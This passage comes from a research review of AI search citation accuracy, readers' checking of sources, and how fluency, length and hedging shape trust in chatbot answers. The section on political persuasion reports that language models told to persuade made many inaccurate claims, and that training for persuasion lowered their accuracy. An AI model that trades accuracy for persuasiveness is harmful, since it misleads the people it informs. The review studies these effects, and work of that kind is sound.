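| Liu and colleagues | February–March 2023 | Searches, Reddit questions and essay topics | A sentence without full support from its own citations | 48.5% |
| CJR | February 2025 | Excerpts from news articles | A wrong answer about an excerpt's source | Over 60% |
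| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | News questions | An answer with a significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Second half of 2025 | Debunked claims | A factual statement without support from its sources | 14–26% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches | A claim without support from any cited page | 11% |

The measured rate of support can depend on whether sentences, facts or whole answers are counted. In the earlier example, citations fully supported three of five sentences, a recall of 60%. If each sentence contains two facts, and the citations support one of the two in each failing sentence, then eight of the ten facts are supported, or 80%. Counting whole answers instead lowers the supported share if an answer fails whenever any of its claims lacks support. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of Overviews contained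 at least one such claim.

Audits also differ in which citations can count as support for a claim. Liu and colleagues accepted support only from the citations in the sentence itself, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page the Overview cited. The typical Overview cited eight pages, so a claim could pass Xu and colleagues' test even if a reader would have to search all eight to find the evidence.

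The choice of products affects the results as much as the definition does. Leaving out YouChat raises average recall in the 2023 audit from 51.5% to 65%, and leaving out Gemini cuts the broadcasters' figure from 31% to about 18%. The mix of questions can have a similar effect. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, whereas Vykopal and colleagues chose subjects because they attract misinformation.

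Links vary from run to run, so an audit that runs each question once captures just one of many possible sets of links. Martinez describes an audit that repeated its questions on four engines over 45 days. Only about 34–42% of the sources that appeared on either of two days appeared on both.

The BBC came closest to repeating the measurement when its journalists rated answers from the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in mid-2025. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This suggests improvement, but the figure covers accuracy and context as well as sourcing, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of several assistants between rounds. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the press release for the international study, reports that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.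 In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results.

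## Do readers check sources, and does checking protect them?

Most people don't open a chatbot's sources, but links to accurate pages can lead them to accept fewer wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 Americans, real and relevant sources cut agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%.

### An experiment with real sources

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment in August 2024. To find questions that people could not answer from memory, they wrote 32 based on facts in two National Geographic Kids books, tried them on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

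Each participant answered eight questions, each shown with a reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The eight replies covered every combination of three features: a right or wrong answer, an explanation or none, and three clickable sources or none. An explanation was a paragraph of supporting detail, which real chatbots usually give unasked. The researchers wrote the explanations with ChatGPT and collected the sources with Perplexity. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

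Every question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong reply was right. The table gives participants' accuracy in all eight conditions, along with d′ (higher when they were better at telling right replies from wrong ones) and c (lower when they accepted replies more readily), both calculated from these accuracy figures.

| Reply | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | d′ | c |
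|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When Theta gave no explanation, sources raised agreement with its right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ improved) and barely changed their overall tendency to agree (c). Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong.

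Chatbots seldom give a bare answer with links, so comparing explanations with and without sources comes closest to everyday use. In that comparison, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that 5.9-point drop is slightly over six points, so the benefit is less certain than the headline result.

Accuracy is low throughout the table largely because of the choice of questions. When participants saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their deliberately hard questions and do not expect it to hold in general, so the comparisons between types of reply are more informative than the overall rate of overreliance.

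Sources also led fewer people to accept wrong answers, even though they made those answers seem better justified. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised the average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%. Researchers who had collected only these ratings would probably have concluded that sources made wrong answers more dangerous.

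The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats the experiment as the cleanest evidence that cues which make an answer easier to check work differently from cues which make it look authoritative. The distinction is useful, but a link can be both kinds of cue, because it lets readers check the answer and also makes the answer look better justified to those who don't check it.

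### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. By those figures, Brazil has roughly half of the continent's population, well short of the two-thirds required for a yes.

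People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately or assign them at random, so the three questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

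Perhaps more strikingly, seven people in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The replies were short and needed no specialist knowledge, and the researchers expected most people to be able to spot the contradiction. A contradiction would be much easier to miss in a long answer about tax law or a drug interaction.

### Sources alone or sources with an explanation?

People did best with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right. Which design gives better results overall therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. If p is the share of questions it answers correctly, the table gives the following expected accuracy, in percent:

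sources alone = 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p)

sources with an explanation = 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p)

Compared with sources plus the explanation, sources alone gain 8.7 points on wrong answers and lose 6.5 points on right ones. If p is the chatbot's accuracy, the two designs are equal when 8.7(1 − p) = 6.5p, so p is about 0.57. Above 57% accuracy, adding the explanation helps more than it hurts. The next table extends the calculation to all four designs and adds a person who accepts every answer.

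| Chatbot accuracy | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 57% | 47.7% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 57% |
| 80% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 68.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

The break-even point is only a rough guide. Each condition has 308 answers, so the gaps of 8.7 and 6.5 points each have a margin of error of about seven points, and the true break-even point could be far from 57%. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a reliable chatbot the same way they treated Theta, which was right half the time. Kim and colleagues set Theta's accuracy well below that of chatbots at the time, and they leave open whether the effects would change with a more accurate one.

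The last column shows that participants would have done better by accepting every answer if the chatbot was right more than about 54% of the time. This is because they rejected at least a fifth of the right answers, on questions that the researchers had picked because people's own guesses were usually wrong. More rejections would be justified on a subject the reader knows something about, so the result is not a reason to stop questioning chatbots that pass that threshold.

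If a chatbot answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, people using the version with both features would reject about five fewer right answers than people given sources alone, and accept about two more wrong ones. Sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### How often people check

In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, 74 did so some of the time, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants opened a source for about 26% of the replies that had any. The rate was 64% in a smaller, earlier study in which the researchers watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, apparently because people check more when someone is watching.

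Other experiments found less checking. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation number as a check. They recorded checks for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. The share of people who read the cited page was probably lower. People who saw five citations checked more often than those who saw one.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The study is very small, but these rates are low for people whose whole task was to judge accuracy.

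The rates are even lower when people search for their own purposes. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April and found AI summaries for 12,593 of them. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after visiting one without (16%).

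Pew's method could have missed some clicks. Pew collected at most three links per summary, although some cited more, and a phone might show no sources until the user tapped a button. Google may also have changed some summaries between the original search in March and the repeat in April. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, which would raise the figure.

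A Google spokesperson said Pew's study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. In MediaPost's *Google hits back at Pew report*, the company added that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop overall. In a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*, Pew's Aaron Smith told BBC News that the findings were broadly consistent with those of independent web analytics firms.

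This dispute is mostly about whether AI summaries take traffic away from websites. Pew's raw comparison is open to challenge on that point, because questions and longer searches are more likely to produce a summary and may lead to fewer clicks anyway. In a later conference paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew team (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences remained significant after they controlled for the wording and length of the search and for each person's habits. The study was observational, so they make no causal claim.

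Google's objection is weaker against the 1% figure, because Google handles so many searches that it could send out billions of clicks a day even if almost nobody opened the links in its summaries. But a low click rate doesn't mean that people failed to check 99% of the answers that needed checking. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours may have no reason to look further, and someone with doubts can open an ordinary search result instead.

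When people can search freely, many check an answer without clicking its citations. In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a chatbot supplied working links, and a button below it opened a Google search for the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary pages participants visited, so counting citation clicks would have missed nearly all of this checking. These participants may have been unusually diligent, though, since they had agreed to install tracking software and earned a small bonus for each right answer.

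Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. These replies do not necessarily conflict with the browsing records, since a person who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully claim to check sometimes. For the same reason, a survey is a poor way to measure how often people check.

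Effort is one reason for the gap. One interviewee in the study by Warren and colleagues said they would skip the links when in a rush because opening them meant "extra work". The same person took a high confidence label to mean the chatbot had already checked its answer. Interviewees liked designs that showed the relevant source passage beside the claim, so they wouldn't have to search the page for it.

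### Are people who click different from those who don't?

When Theta was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' study got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they ignored the sources. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question, an average of 2.11 minutes versus 1.08.

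Participants who clicked were 13 points more accurate on the wrong answers, but clicking may not have caused the difference. The researchers randomly assigned the sources, while participants chose whether to open them. Careful people may click more and also think harder about the answer, in which case they would have done better even without the links. Someone may also click because an answer already looks wrong. Kim and colleagues found that people who clicked rated Theta's justifications lower, but could not tell whether the doubt came before or after the click. The same uncertainty applies to Ding and colleagues' finding that people gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

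Yazan and colleagues' data show that such comparisons can mislead. People who generally consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, were more accurate than people who did not. But the researchers did not find that people were more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than usual. The advantage therefore seems to come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion, and perhaps from how they weigh it, rather than from the extra consultation itself. Visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy, either between people or across one person's questions.

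Selection can also hide a benefit of checking. If people open sources mainly when a question confuses them, they were already less likely to answer correctly than people who don't, so comparing the two groups will understate how much the source helped.

Assigning sources at random avoids part of the problem. Averaged over replies with and without explanations, sources raised people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong from 19.5% to about 27.4%, and differences between people cannot easily explain that gain. People opened a source in only a quarter of these cases. If the whole gain of about eight points came from those cases, clicking must have raised accuracy in them by about 32 points, with a wide margin of error from about 13 to 51. That estimate is far higher than the simple comparison implies. Sources may also have affected people who never opened them, for instance by making them think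 longer about the answer. The experiment gives good evidence that offering these sources helped, but much weaker evidence of how much clicking contributed.

### Why the quality of the sources matters

Kim and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that people hardly mark an answer down for a broken link. The difference is partly due to the pages the links led to. To get sources for a wrong answer, the researchers asked Perplexity why that answer was correct. It still returned real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, as far as the researchers could check. Participants who opened them could therefore find evidence against Theta's answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against its answer when the links contradicted it.

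Checking is most useful when a wrong answer cites a correct source. The researchers expect that junk sources or broken links would not help, and warn that such links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Audits have found many citations that do not support the text, so readers of real AI search answers cannot count on the same protection.

A broken or irrelevant link can at least alert the reader who opens it. One participant in the think-aloud study became less confident in an answer after finding that some of its links did not open or led to nothing relevant.

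Checking a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake makes the mistake look confirmed. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict. One asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The answer was Colombia, but the chatbot told half the participants that it was Venezuela, and a Wikipedia article on highly biodiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia. Such pages may be one reason visits to ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate. The researchers suggest another reason, that participants started from the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed with it.

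People can check good sources and still accept a wrong answer. In the think-aloud study, one participant was working out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until a source exposed the error. In four other cases, people looked at the sources and still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. In the main experiment, participants who opened a source behind one of Theta's wrong answers still got the question wrong 63% of the time.

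## Do longer and more fluent answers seem more correct than they are?

A longer explanation tends to make people more confident that a chatbot's answer is right, even when it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In political conversations, chatbots tend to be more persuasive when they make more factual claims, and those claims are often less accurate. It is less clear whether readable prose has its own effect, because most studies of chatbots change several features of the text at once.

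### What "fluent" can mean

People use the word "fluent" for at least four properties of an answer: ease of reading, length in words, detail (the number of specific claims or reasons), and confident tone.

Suppose a chatbot answers, "The bridge opened in 1932." Larger type would make the answer easier to read. Adding "which is when people could first use it" would make it longer but no more detailed, while adding the architect's name and the cost would make it both longer and more detailed. Adding "definitely" before "opened" would make it sound more confident. None of these changes would affect whether the date is right.

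Shortening chatbot answers might reduce overreliance if their length misleads readers, but it would do little if the cause is a confident tone.

### Why easy statements seem true

Processing fluency is the ease people feel when they take in a word, a picture or a statement. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews experiments in which people treated this ease as a sign of truth.

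The classic experiments used repetition. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues had people listen to 40 statements, some true and some false, such as "The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947". In a later session, they heard 20 of those statements again, mixed with 20 new ones, and rated the repeated ones more likely to be true. In 1992, Begg and colleagues told people that everything one of two speakers said was false. But people later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

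Repetition can also make a claim seem true through memory, since people may recall hearing it before and take that as confirmation. Reber and Schwarz avoided this problem in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999) by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easy-to-see blue or red and others in paler colours. Students judged the easy-to-see statements true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about half a standard deviation for repetition.

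Wording can have a similar effect. In an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same but doesn't rhyme.

Judging by ease isn't necessarily irrational. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to argue that ease is a useful sign of truth if most of the statements a person meets are true:

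P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ P(easy)

In a hypothetical quiz of 100 true and 100 false statements, a contestant has already seen 40 of the true ones and ten of the false ones, so those 50 feel easy. Of the easy statements, 80% are true, compared with 50% of the whole quiz. But ease is evidence of truth only when true statements feel easy more often than false ones do. A language model words a false date as smoothly as a true one, so the smoothness is no evidence that the date is right.

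Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about polished writing in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. Good prose used to take education and editing, which made it a rough sign of competence. Chatbots make it almost effortless to produce, but readers may still treat it as if it were hard.

People can learn to reverse their habit of believing statements that are easy to read. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained people on statements in which all the easy-to-read ones were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, they judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy-to-read ones. Training that used text colour to vary how easy the statements were to read also led people to judge repeated statements true less often than new ones. Chatbot users get no such training, because nobody tells them which of the answers they read are correct.

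The effect of ease also depends on the task. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* explains that repetition makes statements seem truer only if people were not concentrating on accuracy when they first read them. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) found that the effect depends on whether the source of the ease suits the judgement people are making. Results from single sentences in different colours may therefore not apply to a page of chatbot prose.

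### The gap between readers' confidence and the model's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested longer texts in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with model confidence, the probability the model assigns internally to its answer, which users normally don't see.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o, the name of a larger model) answered trivia questions in a few words. For the exam questions, the researchers took the probabilities that the model's next piece of text would be A, B, C or D, and scaled them to add up to one. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, model confidence in A would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked whether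 it was true or false. Model confidence was the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and how certain their wording was.

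Steyvers and colleagues used two measures of confidence. Calibration error shows how far confidence is from actual accuracy. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a reader gives each of 50 answers a 90% chance of being right and each of another 50 a 60% chance. If 30 of the first group (60%) and 20 of the second (40%) are right, the reader's estimates are too high by 30 and 20 percentage points. The calibration error is the average of these two differences, 0.25.

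Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the model's and the readers' scores on each measure.

| Measure | Model | Model confidence | Readers, default explanations | Gap | Readers, matched wording |
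|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.225 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 | 0.694 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 | 0.652 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, so they contained useful information about errors that readers didn't get.

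The calibration gap is less consistent. It was large for the two models that answered exam questions, mainly because readers were overconfident. It was very small for GPT-4o, partly because that model's own confidence tended to be too low.

The choice of questions may also have made readers look more overconfident than they normally are. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the discrimination gap, because discrimination depends on how readers rank the answers, not on their average confidence.

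### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, the explanations were long, short or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The model's answer to a given question was meant to stay the same at all three lengths, so the longer explanations did not come with more accurate answers.

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. For short explanations against bare statements, it was over 100. But the extra text did not help readers spot errors. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four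 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read shallowly and used length as a cue. That is plausible, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons, and these may have impressed readers rather than the length itself. To test length alone, researchers would have to pad the same reasons with empty words.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

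Steyvers and colleagues also looked at what happened when an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence. They went back to the ratings from the second experiment and kept only those where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "I am not sure" when model confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

Readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows, although a discrimination gap remained. The improvement in the table is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average discrimination score across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, lower than the 0.694 in the table but still better than the 0.589 for default explanations. There was also an improvement in an additional experiment with 81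 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

Matched wording helped people see which of the model's answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. In the exam part of the study, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices agreed with the model's. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They didn't know enough to find the right answer when they doubted the model's.

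All three models are now old. Newer ones are more accurate and may explain themselves differently, and the sizes of the gaps may have changed. The effect of length is more likely to persist because it concerns how people read, but it also needs testing with current models.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An earlier experiment shows that an explanation can leave people worse off than no help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had used facts from Wikipedia to write claims that were as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help, so each group had only 16 people.

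GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations and reached the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether the standard explanation for that claim was right.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
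| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation judged the claim correctly 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many commented that the explanations looked convincing. In one case, GPT-3.5 supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre with a made-up statement that he ranked third for career wins, when Wikipedia listed him as fifth.

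Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people then did worse when the standard explanation was right. Overall, people were almost equally accurate with explanations and with Wikipedia passages (74% and 73%), but they took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages.

Length alone can't explain these results. The ten passages averaged 188 words each, far more than a short explanation, yet they didn't mislead people in the same way. Unlike the passages, an explanation gave a verdict, with reasons in confident prose. Si and colleagues didn't test these features separately. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, but their experiment had the same limitation.

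### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared answers from GPT-3, an older model, with answers from doctors. They took patients' questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service. Four doctors rated the AI answers for accuracy, and the researchers labelled each one as high or low accuracy.

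In one of their three main experiments, 96 people rated a mixture of these answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the AI's advice, although they were only imagining being the patient.

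The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in length or in Flesch reading ease, a standard score based on the length of words and sentences. But people found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand. This may be because some of the doctors' replies, judging by the examples in the paper, contained typing errors and broken sentences, which the Flesch score does not measure. Ease of reading may have contributed to the trust in AI answers, but Shekar and colleagues did not vary it, and the answers also differed in content and tone.

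An answer could also be labeled "low accuracy" without any doctor judging it inaccurate, if three of the four judged it "maybe" accurate and the fourth judged it accurate. Doctors also rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. Six doctors who did not know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the human ones. Some of the answers that people supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been reasonable.

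### Do more factual claims make a chatbot more persuasive?

The largest experiments on detail come from a team that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

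The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the person's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to a control group, while a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.34.

They then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded people more, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.30 points of extra persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

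Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model and strategy were less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That works out to about nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with about two at most with the other strategies.

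Training for persuasion also made replies less accurate. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among several candidate replies. In their second study, this raised the persuasiveness of the openly available models by 2.32 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

In these results, inaccurate claims look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason those claims persuade. Across all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. The researchers also told one model to use made-up information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage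 points.

The researchers varied the amount of detail by changing the models' instructions, which probably also changed the answers' length, tone and choice of arguments. They measured changes in political opinion, and a change of opinion is not in itself a mistake. They did not ask whether people believed the individual claims, so the results show that answers dense with claims persuade people, but only suggest that such answers seem more correct.

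### Has anyone varied ease of reading alone?

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have varied only how easy a chatbot's answers are to read, but four studies from that year address related questions.

The closest study is *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), which showed 306 people AI translations beside the original text. Some translations were meant to be easy to read, and others stayed closer to the original. For simple stories, people rated the faithful translations higher. For complex literary and philosophical prose, they had no reliable preference, which suggests that they struggled to judge how much of the meaning had survived. The readable versions did not score higher in either case, but they left out or changed some of the content, which may have hidden any benefit of easy reading.

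*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied how warmth and adapting answers to the user's context affect how much a chatbot persuades people. Neither the length of the answers nor their Flesch reading ease predicted persuasion. But adapted answers were 21 words longer and easier to read, and warm answers were also easier to read, so the analysis could not separate the effects of length and reading ease from those of adaptation and warmth.

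In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read scientific texts either in the original or after AI models had repeatedly passed them on to one another. They rated the passed-on versions as more credible and their wording as more appropriately confident, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but what they intended to do did not change to match. The process may have made the prose smoother, but it also removed hedges.

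Zhang and colleagues tested 81 people on true and fabricated summaries, all fluently written. Without any other help, people gave the fabricated ones an average score of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, not a significant difference (p = 0.43). People failed to spot the fluent fabrications. The researchers treat this as confirmation that fluency misleads people, but they tested no clumsily written summaries for comparison, so the result can't show that fluency was the reason.

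The table shows which properties differed in the main studies.

| Study | Ease of reading | Length | Detail | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Varied alone, through colour | Same | Same | Same |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Not controlled | Varied | Changed with length | Varied separately |
| Si and colleagues | Not controlled | Changed with the type of help | Changed with the type of help | Changed with the type of help |
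| Shekar and colleagues | Measured only | Measured only | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Not controlled | Not controlled | Varied through instructions | Not controlled |
| Mao and colleagues | Varied | Not controlled | Changed with ease of reading | Not controlled |

A proper test would present the same claims in both plain and awkward sentences, keep the length similar and the hedges the same, and include both right and wrong answers. If the effect were as small as the effect of colour found in 1999 and each person saw only one version, researchers would need about 930 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

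## Does a chatbot's wording show when it is unsure, and do hedges help readers?

A chatbot's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, because most wrong answers contain no hedge. Hedges can help readers reject wrong answers, but hedges on right answers lead readers to reject some of those too. The benefit depends on how consistently hedges appear on wrong answers and not on right ones, and on whether readers can check an answer elsewhere.

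### How often wrong answers contain a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight (downloadable) models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions both in full, such as "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?", and with the person or thing in question left out, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?"

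The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the incomplete questions, and guessed at the rest. Among the questions they answered, their error rate was 39.1% on complete ones and 52.0% on incomplete ones. Their wording barely reflected the higher error rate. Hedges appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions and 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

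The hedges did carry some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so an answer with a hedge was wrong 64.0% of the time and an answer without one 40.2%. Sadi and colleagues measured how well cautious wording separated wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues' discrimination score. The models scored 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, mainly because hedges were rare. In about two-thirds of all possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, neither answer has a hedge, so the wording gives a reader almost no help in telling which is wrong.

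These models might do better under other conditions. The researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages expressing doubt, and used the lowest reasoning settings, so the models did little or no reasoning before they answered. The researchers also counted answers with only weak hedges, such as "likely", as unhedged. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models could not see, which inflated the error rates.

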